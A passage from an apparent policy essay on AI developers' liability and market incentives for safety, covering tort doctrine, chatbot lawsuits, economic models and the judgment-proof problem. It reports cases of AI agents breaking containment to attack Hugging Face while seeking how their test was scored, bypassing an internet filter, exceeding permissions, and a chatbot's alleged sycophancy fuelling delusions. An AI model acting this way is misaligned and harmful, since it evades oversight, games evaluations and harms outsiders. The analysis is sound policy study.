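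Some plaintiffs are directly challenging the model's character. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT allege, among other things, a "sycophantic design" that pleases and validates users even when they are unwell. One question in those cases is whether courts can apply design-defect analysis to language models at all.

A model is better evidence than a wrecked car in one respect. An expert can run the same conversation a thousand times, with and without the proposed change, and count the harmful answers. This would estimate how much the change reduces the chance of a harmful answer, but not what the user would have done next. The developer holds the old model, its training records and the tests, so the claimant will often choose from alternatives found in the developer's own files.

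A claimant may not need to show that a safer alternative existed. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide in which the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. That test does not require anyone to estimate the cost of a safer version. A developer could therefore be liable for a risk that would have cost too much to remove, or escape liability for omitting a cheap fix because customers had come to expect little safety.

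### Negligence and its rivals

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only form of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Most legal scholars who write about AI would prefer a different rule, but he defends negligence, with qualifications, on two main grounds.

One advantage of the duty to take reasonable care is its breadth. A general-purpose model can cause harm as a chatbot, a tool or an agent, even if nobody has bought it. A developer might use it carelessly inside the company, fail to stop thieves from copying it, or give it away. The duty covers all of these cases, while product liability covers many of them poorly or not at all.

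His other reason is that a court judging negligence can consider benefits to people who never pay the developer. Strict liability charges the developer for harm to outsiders without crediting it for benefits to them, so the developer might withhold a useful capability. Weil objects that negligence has the opposite problem, because a careful developer pays nothing for the harm that remains. Which distortion is worse depends on whether the benefits the developer cannot collect are larger than the harm it does not pay for.

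Negligence law protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage. It covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent might have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cover acts by AI agents that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them.

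He also worries about the cost of proving carelessness. When a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by urging a child to commit suicide, he would let the claimant reach a jury without further evidence of fault. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts can already do this in some cases. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software.

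Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, a danger that Viscusi's account of General Motors illustrated. Society depends on developers to discover those risks, so he calls for regulation before harm occurs.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo told Axios that courts would probably not impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the norms for each are still forming. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

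American law imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that frontier development could conceivably qualify, because few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But it also notes that courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and usually do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this basis once the dangerous object has left its control. That second limit would not protect a developer whose model escaped during an internal test.

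### Is a model a product?

A product liability claim that depends on a safer alternative design still compares costs and benefits, even though product liability is often called strict. Under that label, some claimants can rely on consumers' expectations, and the jury considers the product rather than the company's conduct. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

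The leading federal ruling came in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over harmful conversations between a teenager and a chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the Florida court held the Character.AI app to be a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". The court also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so an appeal court is unlikely to review the decision.

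In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California social media case, the judge held by contrast that the platforms were not products, so the product claims never reached the jury, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In March 2026 the jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence claims can achieve much of what product liability claims would.

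California courts will now face the question for chatbots. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", and National Law Review expects that description to settle the product claims if the court accepts it.

A related pair of suits shows how one conversation can lead to both a customer accident and a third-party accident. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit go ahead alongside hers, reasoning that whether the model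 encouraged harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. The ruling is procedural and does not decide whether OpenAI was careless. Even if the two questions differ, the same precaution could well apply to both deaths, so a court that considered only one would underestimate the harm the precaution prevents.

### Misuse that a developer could foresee

A developer will often argue that someone else did the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, under the modern approach, another person's misuse relieves the developer of liability if the developer could not have foreseen it. AI companies have published many warnings about how people might misuse their models, which makes that defence harder to use. Anthropic's explanation of its biology safeguards, for instance, would weaken the defence of any developer that released a similar model without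 such safeguards. But courts can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and some have shielded gun makers from liability even for misuse that was plainly foreseeable. States may differ over AI in the same way.

Two pending disputes concern how specific the developer's knowledge must be. OpenAI faces suits in a Florida federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The claimants amended their complaints, and OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

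The claimant in *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, alleges that OpenAI knew of the risk. According to extracts from her complaint in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), an automated system flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, but an employee restored it the next day despite chat logs naming people he was stalking. She says she later reported him herself and that OpenAI promised to act but did not.

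If those allegations are true, the missing precaution was a small burden, since OpenAI only had to leave one account closed. The full burden is somewhat larger because automated systems also flag innocent people, who would lose a useful service if the company never reinstated anyone. The test should therefore compare the review OpenAI carried out with a more careful one, which might have taken a trained reviewer another hour.

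### Industry custom and published safety policies

With so few precedents, courts will look at what other developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that failing to follow industry standards and best practice is strong evidence of negligence. Following them, however, does not guarantee safety from a lawsuit. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. This reasoning would also apply if every AI lab omitted the same inexpensive safeguard.

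Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already have some legal force. Htin would go further and presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard. A new EU directive shifts the burden of proof for complex AI systems in a similar way. Texas already gives a safe harbour to developers who comply with NIST's framework or a similar one. Tying liability to a standard would make the burden of precautions easy to calculate, because it becomes the cost of complying. But a standard can omit the precaution that would have prevented the accident, and a developer that is safe from liability once it complies has no legal reason to look for that precaution.

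A developer's own safety policy is a different sort of evidence, because it records which dangers the company foresaw and which precautions it thought practicable. A claimant could use a broken commitment to show both. A company worried about lawsuits would therefore be sensible to promise less or write vaguely. California and New York limit that option by requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. But a company can still choose modest commitments, and a court would then have to decide whether they were reasonable.

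### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

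According to OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack ran from July 11 to 13. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

**The missing precaution.** The test's isolation failed, since the agents could reach one another and an outside company. Monitoring also failed or was absent, because nobody stopped the test in time despite tens of thousands of unsanctioned messages. A claimant would not have to explain why the agents behaved as they did, because better isolation and live monitoring are changes to the test, and an expert could assess them without understanding the model.

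**Cost of the precautions.** Isolating the test would mostly have taken engineering work, although sealing a test off completely may make it less realistic. OpenAI's later overhead of 20% gives a rough estimate of the cost of monitoring. As an invented example, suppose the test used $5 million of compute and monitoring would have cost $1 million. If monitoring would have cut the chance of a breakout from 5% to 1%, OpenAI should have paid for it as long as the average breakout would do more than $25 million of damage. If the test had used a tenth of the compute, the threshold would be $2.5 million.

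**Foreseeability.** Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a hypothetical company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment. They thought the company could plausibly be liable under existing law. OpenAI was testing agents' ability to break into computers, so it had good reason to expect that they might try to break into ones they weren't supposed to. Cooperation among hundreds of agents was harder to predict, but courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about.

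OpenAI could not easily blame the agents either. A California law passed in 2025 stops defendants from using the defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

**The loss.** Hand's formula uses the loss a developer should have expected beforehand, averaged over everything that might have gone wrong. An attack on a hospital or a bank would have been worse than the one that occurred, so the actual damage to Hugging Face is not enough to estimate the expected loss. The damage to Hugging Face would include the cost of investigating the breach, repairing systems and dealing with affected users. OpenAI's own losses, such as its pauses in training, also count when weighing costs and benefits for society as a whole, but Hugging Face could not recover them.

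On these facts, OpenAI probably failed the cost-benefit test, at least on isolation. The $25 million estimate of the average loss is debatable, but a company that tests hundreds of agents for hacking ability would need to be very confident that a breakout would be minor before it cut spending on containment.

Hugging Face might still struggle to win damages. Product liability probably would not apply, because OpenAI was using the agents internally and had not sold them. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is possible in principle, since the agents had not left OpenAI's control, but Calo's doubts apply here too. Negligence is the natural claim, but a court might class most of Hugging Face's costs as purely financial, and Ramakrishnan finds that the existing duty does not cover such losses. His proposed extension would cover them, because a person who did what the agents did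 would have committed a crime.

Public authorities do not face that obstacle. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. The request may be a first step towards claims under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

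## What safety earns besides lower damages and a better name

A developer that feared neither lawsuits nor bad publicity would still have reasons to make its models safer. Customers may pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents, and some accidents damage the developer's own business. These incentives matter most where the law is weak, as it probably is for Hugging Face's financial losses. But some of them depend on pleasing customers, and those give a developer little reason to protect anyone else.

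### Customers who pay for reliability

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and spares the buyer $100 of accident losses. A buyer who understands this will pay $25 more for the saw, so the manufacturer fits the guard without the threat of a lawsuit. The maker of a coding agent is in the same position if $25 of extra testing per subscriber would prevent $100 of lost work.

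Buyers reward safety they can see. Volvo has been able to charge a premium for its cars, apparently because they did especially well in crash tests. Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly because it fitted them with parachutes. Buyers also avoid products they believe are dangerous, though the risk they perceive may differ from the real one. The market share of Tylenol, a painkiller, fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and recovered to 24% after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, although a US study later blamed the drivers.

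From evidence like this, Polinsky and Shavell drew the controversial conclusion that product liability probably costs more than it is worth for many widely sold products, such as cars and drugs. By product liability they mean every kind of liability that manufacturers owe their own customers. They credit it only with the safety it adds to what buyers and regulators already bring about, and they expect that addition to be small for many such products. The studies they reviewed, of light aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, had found no measurable gain in safety from liability. Getting a dollar to a victim also takes more than a dollar in legal expenses.

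*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) called this evidence scant. It argued that markets react late, citing defective Firestone tires that had probably caused several hundred deaths before the recall. It also argued that buyers and regulators would know less about dangers without lawsuits. In interviews from 1983, executives of large firms indicated that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave them no clear direction. If liability and regulation do duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to scrap regulation as to scrap liability.

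Polinsky and Shavell's reply, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, denied that they wanted to end liability for all widely sold products. It also pointed out that their critics had cited no study in which liability reduced accident rates. Both sides were arguing over a handful of studies that used rough measures, and when such studies find no effect, that is weak evidence that none exists.

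The argument for relying on markets depends on regulation as well as on wide sales and press coverage. Popular chatbots are widely sold and journalists quickly report their faults, but frontier models face far less regulation than cars or drugs do. Polinsky and Shavell also expect buyers to respond weakly when a harm is small, rare, slow to appear, concealed or hard to trace to the product. For example, a customer whose coding agent deletes a database knows what happened, but a patient who took slightly wrong advice from a chatbot may never find out.

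Polinsky and Shavell, two leading sceptics of product liability, also confine their scepticism to cases where the victims are customers. They do not claim that markets protect third parties, and they think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm, such as fishermen whose waters an oil company pollutes or families who live beside a chemical plant that explodes.

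### How accident costs turn into fees

Many of a frontier developer's customers are businesses that build its model into their own services. When the model makes a mistake, the business often bears the financial loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how that loss can reach the developer. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

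The model has one AI provider and several competing businesses, and each tries to maximise its profit. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each business negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples used. At the third step, a business weighs the cost of more examples against the profit it loses to accidents. It chooses *k* to minimise *bA/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk*. Its best choice is

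*k\* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)*, where *k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *k\** is the number of examples the business collects itself.
- *k_m* is the total it wants the model to have, counting the provider's contribution.
- *n* is the number of examples the provider uses, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well they carry over to the business's own tasks. The provider's work is therefore worth *n^ρ* of the business's own examples.
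- *b* is what accidents add to the cost of each unit the business produces if nobody does any extra safety training.
- *β* measures how quickly accident costs fall as the number of examples grows.
- *A* is the profit the business loses for each unit by which its production cost rises.
- *λ* is the price of one example.

The formula for *k_m* is another case of the last-dollar rule, since the business stops collecting examples when one more costs as much as it saves. Suppose *β* = 1 and *bA/λ* = 10,000. Then *k_m* is √10,000 = 100. If the provider's training is worth 64 examples, the business collects the other 36. At an invented price of $1,000 each, they cost the business $36,000 and reduce its accident losses from $156,250 to $100,000.

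If the provider does more, so that its training is worth 81 examples, the business cuts its own contribution to 19 and the total remains 100. The business saves $17,000, but the product is no safer. The product becomes safer only when the provider's contribution passes 100.

That saving makes a safer model worth more to the business, and the provider can get part of the extra value when the two negotiate the fee. The provider therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody ever blames it for an accident.

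The provider may still do too little, because it receives only part of what its work is worth. Suppose the improvement from 64 to 81 costs the provider $150,000, and it has 12 business customers on subscriptions and captures half of what each one saves. The businesses would save $204,000 in total, so the work is worth doing, but the provider would collect only $102,000 and so doesn't do it. The businesses would gain by jointly paying for the work, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided. With 20 customers, the provider would collect $170,000 and go ahead. A developer that serves a large market therefore has a stronger incentive, because one round of training benefits every customer.

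Usage-based fees weaken that incentive. They raise the cost of each unit a business sells, so it sells less, and the provider earns less from each safety improvement. When the businesses compete, one with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which leads all of them to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. But competition also shrinks the profits that safety protects, and Tsoy finds that it can lower total safety spending.

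### Passing liability on

The same bargaining limits what liability can achieve. If a new law shifts part of the existing accident costs from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match. Tsoy finds that nobody's profit or safety spending changes. This assumes the provider and each business negotiate over the business's own safety work as well as the fee, so the provider can insist on a minimum level of safety work.

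Making the companies pay for harm that previously went uncompensated gives them more reason to prevent accidents. It also makes AI less profitable, so they use less of it and have less to gain from improving it. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of the accidents that the new liability covers. Lawmakers can change safety spending by requiring compensation for more victims, but shifting liability between two companies that already have a contract may not change it.

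Tsoy also works out the effects of regulation, assuming perfect enforcement. In the example, a law requiring every finished product to have at least 90 examples' worth of training would change nothing, since businesses already choose 100. A minimum of 120 would raise the total to 120. If a rule instead required the provider's own model to contribute 81 examples' worth, the businesses would cut back and save money, and the total would stay at 100.

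Fines raise *b*, and quadrupling *b* would double *k_m* to 200. Subsidies lower the price of examples, which has a similar effect, but someone has to fund them. Very strict rules could lead businesses to do without AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy does not test this theory against data from real companies and explicitly excludes catastrophes from it. In the model, accidents rise in proportion to use and fall smoothly as training data accumulate. This plausibly describes bad legal advice from a chatbot, which happens often enough to be counted, but not an attack with a biological weapon, which may never happen and whose victims would have no contract through which to recover their losses.

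### Work that customers cannot see

The businesses in Tsoy's model know how much safety training the provider has done before they agree a fee. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) instead models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who pays to use an AI system that sometimes produces convincing falsehoods. The expert knows how accurate the technology is in general but cannot observe how much the system's developer spends on making it more accurate.

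The price the expert will pay then depends on the accuracy she expects. If the developer spends more without her knowing, it bears the cost but the price stays the same, so in this model only liability gives it a reason to spend more.

A company can partly solve the problem by volunteering to pay for harm. Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can work as a commitment. Having to pay for infringements gives Microsoft a reason to prevent them, and customers can rely on that without inspecting the software.

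Real customers fall somewhere between these two models. They can learn from test results and their own use how often an AI model invents a source or breaks a program, but they learn almost nothing about a fault that appears once in ten million conversations. The price premium for reliability will therefore mostly reward firms for preventing common faults, which are seldom the most dangerous.

### Safety that is part of the product

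Goldberg and Zipursky objected to using aircraft as evidence about liability because the technology that keeps a plane in the air also prevents its worst hazard. A manufacturer would work hard on that technology even if no one could sue.

Some AI safety work also makes the product more useful. Developers train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and this can both make a model follow instructions more faithfully and stop it giving toxic or unqualified advice. A business will give more work to an agent that stays within its task than to one that enters systems it has no permission to use. Developers would probably do most of this work for these benefits alone.

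Safety and usefulness no longer overlap when a precaution blocks something a customer wants. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it does not hold for a filter that blocks a biologist's questions about viruses.

Greater reliability can also increase total harm. If an improvement halves accidents per task and customers then give the agent three times as many tasks, total accidents rise by half. Customers may accept this because they benefit from the extra work, but third parties suffer some of the extra accidents without that benefit.

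### Halted training and shelved releases

Some accidents interrupt the developer's own work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, after concluding that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

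A second interruption followed within a month. On September 20 an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

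OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a halt to outside cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk training environments.

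Anthropic's accounts suggest what such interruptions might cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spends about $33 million a day on compute for training, research and internal use. A two-week pause that left a tenth of that compute idle would waste about $46 million. The real waste could be smaller, because a company can move chips to other work.

Delaying a new model's release also costs revenue. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. If a new model would raise that revenue by 1%, each month of delay would cost about $33 million.

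Such losses alone can justify a precaution. In the earlier hypothetical example, monitoring was worth buying if the average breakout would do more than $25 million of damage. A developer that expected to lose $46 million through a pause should have paid for the monitoring even if it would owe outside victims nothing. If those figures are roughly right, OpenAI had enough incentive to contain its agents, and its mistake was to underestimate the chance that they would escape.

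### Why a developer stops

Developers choose whether to pause training after an accident and bear the cost of doing so. A company interested purely in profit would pause only if it expected continuing to cost more. The prospect of a pause therefore encourages precaution only to the extent that the developer already has some reason to pause.

OpenAI said it paused training for safety reasons and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press. It also had commercial reasons to pause, because state attorneys general were asking about the first breach, and a second one on the same scale could have brought lawsuits and frightened business customers. Safety and commercial interest both favored a pause, so the decision does not show which mattered more.

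The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is no better as a test. An agent that exceeds its permissions might harm strangers, but it is also a bad product, since few businesses would give it access to their records. A company with no concern for the public could well have held it back. Anthropic's pause may also have had a commercial reason, since the company was a few weeks from publishing a prospectus and another accident would have come at a bad time.

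A firm's motives are easier to distinguish when a danger falls almost entirely on outsiders and the precaution annoys customers. Anthropic's decision to block most biology queries on Fable 5 is an example. The block made the product worse for paying customers, few of whom would have noticed the danger it was meant to reduce. Anthropic could not have made that decision to please them, though fear of liability or regulation could have contributed.

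### Theft and sabotage

A thief who copies a model gets what the developer spent the most on without paying for it. If the thief is a competitor, the developer may lose sales for years. The developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to protect the model. This protection also benefits outsiders, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

The developer's commercial interest in preventing theft only partly matches the public's interest in safety. A small group that stole a model to plan one attack would take no customers from the developer, but it might do far more harm to the public than a competitor would. The same locks and access controls obstruct both kinds of thief, so much of the security that keeps out competitors also protects the public. However, the developer has no commercial reason to add measures that matter only against attackers. A company that publishes its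 models for anyone to download has given up the commercial return from preventing theft.

Sabotage by a developer's own AI system would hurt the developer first. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. A model with that much access could plant faults in code, corrupt experiments or leak secrets. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra guards against damage to OpenAI as well as to others.

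This return covers more than customer accidents. If a model escaped its developer's control, the escape would probably begin on the developer's computers, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Monitoring those computers therefore protects anyone the model would have gone on to harm.

### Staff and investors

Employees know more than customers about what a company has and hasn't tested. They may also care about people who will never buy its products. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that technology workers had already shown a great deal of concern about the social effects of the systems they were building. If neglecting safety drives such workers away, a developer has a financial reason to protect third parties. To use invented figures, if replacing a researcher cost $2 million, a precaution that kept ten of them would save the company $20 million, not counting the value of any accidents it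 prevented.

It is unclear how many people would leave. In September 2026 NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. He gave up money by leaving, which makes his concern credible. But one resignation is little evidence about the rest of the staff, and more spending on safety might not have kept him, since the Future of Life Institute had ranked Anthropic first for its safety practices.

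Departures can also weaken the pressure they are supposed to put on a firm. When the employees most worried about safety leave, those who remain are less worried on average, and fewer people may argue for caution in the next dispute over a precaution.

Investors could penalize carelessness by demanding a higher return from a company that might suffer a ruinous accident. Even a small drop in the company's valuation could be a large sum. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. At that valuation, a 0.1% fall would be $1.4 billion, several times the roughly $360 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in half a year.

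There is little sign of such a penalty so far. OpenAI was seeking a valuation well above March's $852 billion, despite the breach, two pauses and a shelved model since then, though the valuation might have been higher without them. Investors also have trouble judging what they are paying for, since Anthropic told them the returns on its own safety spending were unclear. Lenders and insurers may examine a developer more closely, and insurers could then charge lower premiums for precautions that shareholders overlook.

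### Customers who want fewer limits

Some customers see a safeguard as a defect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that loses revenue by refusing to build a facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties. Governments are likely buyers of such a system, and the people whose liberties are at stake have no part in the sale. Microsoft argued for regulation that would require every company to invest in safeguards against misuse of facial recognition. A firm that turns down business has an interest in rules that stop its rivals from accepting it.

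Anthropic had a more serious dispute of this kind in February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. The company had refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic still took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, so it survived the loss of federal business. A smaller developer that depended on public contracts might not have been able to refuse.

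Procurement can also reward safety. A government that bought only from developers with tested safeguards would be paying for safety as any other customer does, and it could demand protection for the public as well as for itself. Whether procurement rewards or discourages safety depends on what the agency wants to do with the model.

### Protection from a third-party catastrophe

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that market forces supplement liability for product accidents and small risks, but put too little pressure on firms to prevent catastrophes that harm people outside the market. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding that gap. The returns described above still support his conclusion, though the support differs between misuse and loss of control.

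The newer classifiers that stop people from using Claude to make weapons cost roughly $60 million a year. They earn money mainly by letting Anthropic sell a model it would otherwise have held back. A model that raised the company's revenue by 2% would earn about $54 million a month, so releasing it five weeks earlier would cover a year's cost of the classifiers. Customers do not pay extra for the classifiers, and some biologists would pay to be rid of them. The classifiers also do not keep an agent out of the developer's own files.

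But that return exists only because Anthropic would not release the model unprotected. A developer without such a policy could sell the model immediately, and the classifiers would earn it nothing. Something other than customer demand, such as a law, a binding commitment or pressure from staff, has to make release depend on the safeguard. A developer that wants to sell more then has a strong reason to make the safeguard cheaper, which may help explain why the cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell so quickly.

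Developers have a stronger private incentive to prevent a model's escape, because containment and monitoring protect them and their customers as well as everyone else. But this incentive still leads them to spend less than society would want. Suppose one more layer of monitoring would cost $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an escape that kills 10,000 people by one in 10,000. At the US government's value of a life, it would prevent $14.2 million of expected harm a year, more than it costs. For the developer to buy it out of self-interest, the escape would have to cost the company $100 billion. Lost fees, idle chips and departing researchers would cost far less than that, and only the collapse of the company itself would be a private loss on that scale.

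## Harm larger than the developer can pay

Damages could impose the $100 billion loss that would make the extra monitoring worth buying. American accident law generally sets no limit on the total a company can owe the people it injures, so a court could in principle award that much or more. But a developer with $20 billion can pay only $20 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the rest. Economists call any company that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof", however rich it is.

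A law that limited damages to $20 billion would have much the same effect on the developer's incentives. However, a legislature chooses a legal limit openly and can lift it. The limit set by a company's assets changes with its finances, differs between competitors and is partly under the company's control.

### The trillion-dollar example with limited assets

The earlier trillion-dollar example assumed that the developer could pay for all the harm. Suppose instead that the rule is strict liability and victims could collect at most $200 billion. The developer's expected damages each year are then the yearly chance of the accident multiplied by $200 billion.

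| Safeguards | Yearly cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Expected damages the developer pays | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Basic | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Full | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion |

The developer now stops at basic safeguards. Moving to full safeguards would cost another $1.5 billion a year and prevent $3 billion of expected harm, but it would save the developer only $0.6 billion in damages. The developer would choose full safeguards only if other returns, such as extra sales or fewer interruptions, exceeded $0.9 billion a year. Full safeguards lower the yearly chance of the accident by 0.3 percentage points, so if those returns came only from avoiding the accident, the accident would have to cost the developer more than $300 billion on top of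 the damages.

In the earlier notation, *A*, the assets that victims can reach, replaces *L*, the developer's loss, so the developer stops adding to its safety spending where *−p′(x)A = 1*.

Shavell's formal analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) found that this situation also distorts the decision to take on a risky activity at all. His example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility has only $100 million to lose. Similarly, if the AI developer's model earns $3 billion a year, as before, the developer makes a profit of $1.5 billion and keeps the model running. Society loses $2.5 billion a year, because the basic safeguards and the remaining harm together cost $5.5 billion.

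The developer could remove the limit by insuring itself for the full $1 trillion, but it has no profit motive to do so. With full safeguards, a fair premium would be $2 billion a year. Only $0.4 billion of that would cover losses the developer would otherwise bear, and the other $1.6 billion would cover compensation it could not otherwise pay. Shavell shows that a company indifferent to risk would buy no insurance in this position.

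### Why negligence can induce more care

How much the developer must have at stake before it buys each level of safeguards depends on the liability rule.

| Assets victims can reach | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 billion | None | None |
| $100 billion to $300 billion | Basic | Basic |
| $300 billion to $500 billion | Basic | Full |
| Over $500 billion | Full | Full |

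Under strict liability, a developer with full safeguards still has a 0.2% yearly chance of losing everything. Moving from basic to full safeguards lowers its risk by only 0.3 percentage points, so the move is worth the extra $1.5 billion only if the developer has more than $500 billion to lose. Under negligence, a developer with full safeguards owes nothing, so the same move removes its whole 0.5% risk and is worth $1.5 billion once it has $300 billion to lose. Shavell proves more generally that under negligence, companies start to take the efficient amount of care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might cause.

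Negligence has this advantage only if a careless developer is held liable for every accident. Two in five of the accidents that happen under basic safeguards would also have happened under full ones. If courts could identify those and excuse the developer, its chance of having to pay under basic safeguards would be 0.3% instead of 0.5%, and the threshold under negligence would rise to $500 billion, the same as under strict liability. Courts usually ask only whether carelessness more probably than not caused the harm. Here the probability is three in five, so a court that could not tell the accidents apart would hold the developer liable for all of them, and the threshold would stay at $300 billion.

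Economists also disagree about which rule works better under other assumptions. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that negligence may produce less care than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches a similar conclusion for precautions that cost money, as most of a developer's do. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, also assume that precautions cost money, but in their model negligence leads to efficient care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. If a developer has under $100 billion, however, neither rule gives it a reason to buy even basic safeguards.

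### Spending money that is already at risk

Shavell modeled care as effort, which doesn't use up a company's money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a company facing bankruptcy may take too much care if care costs money.

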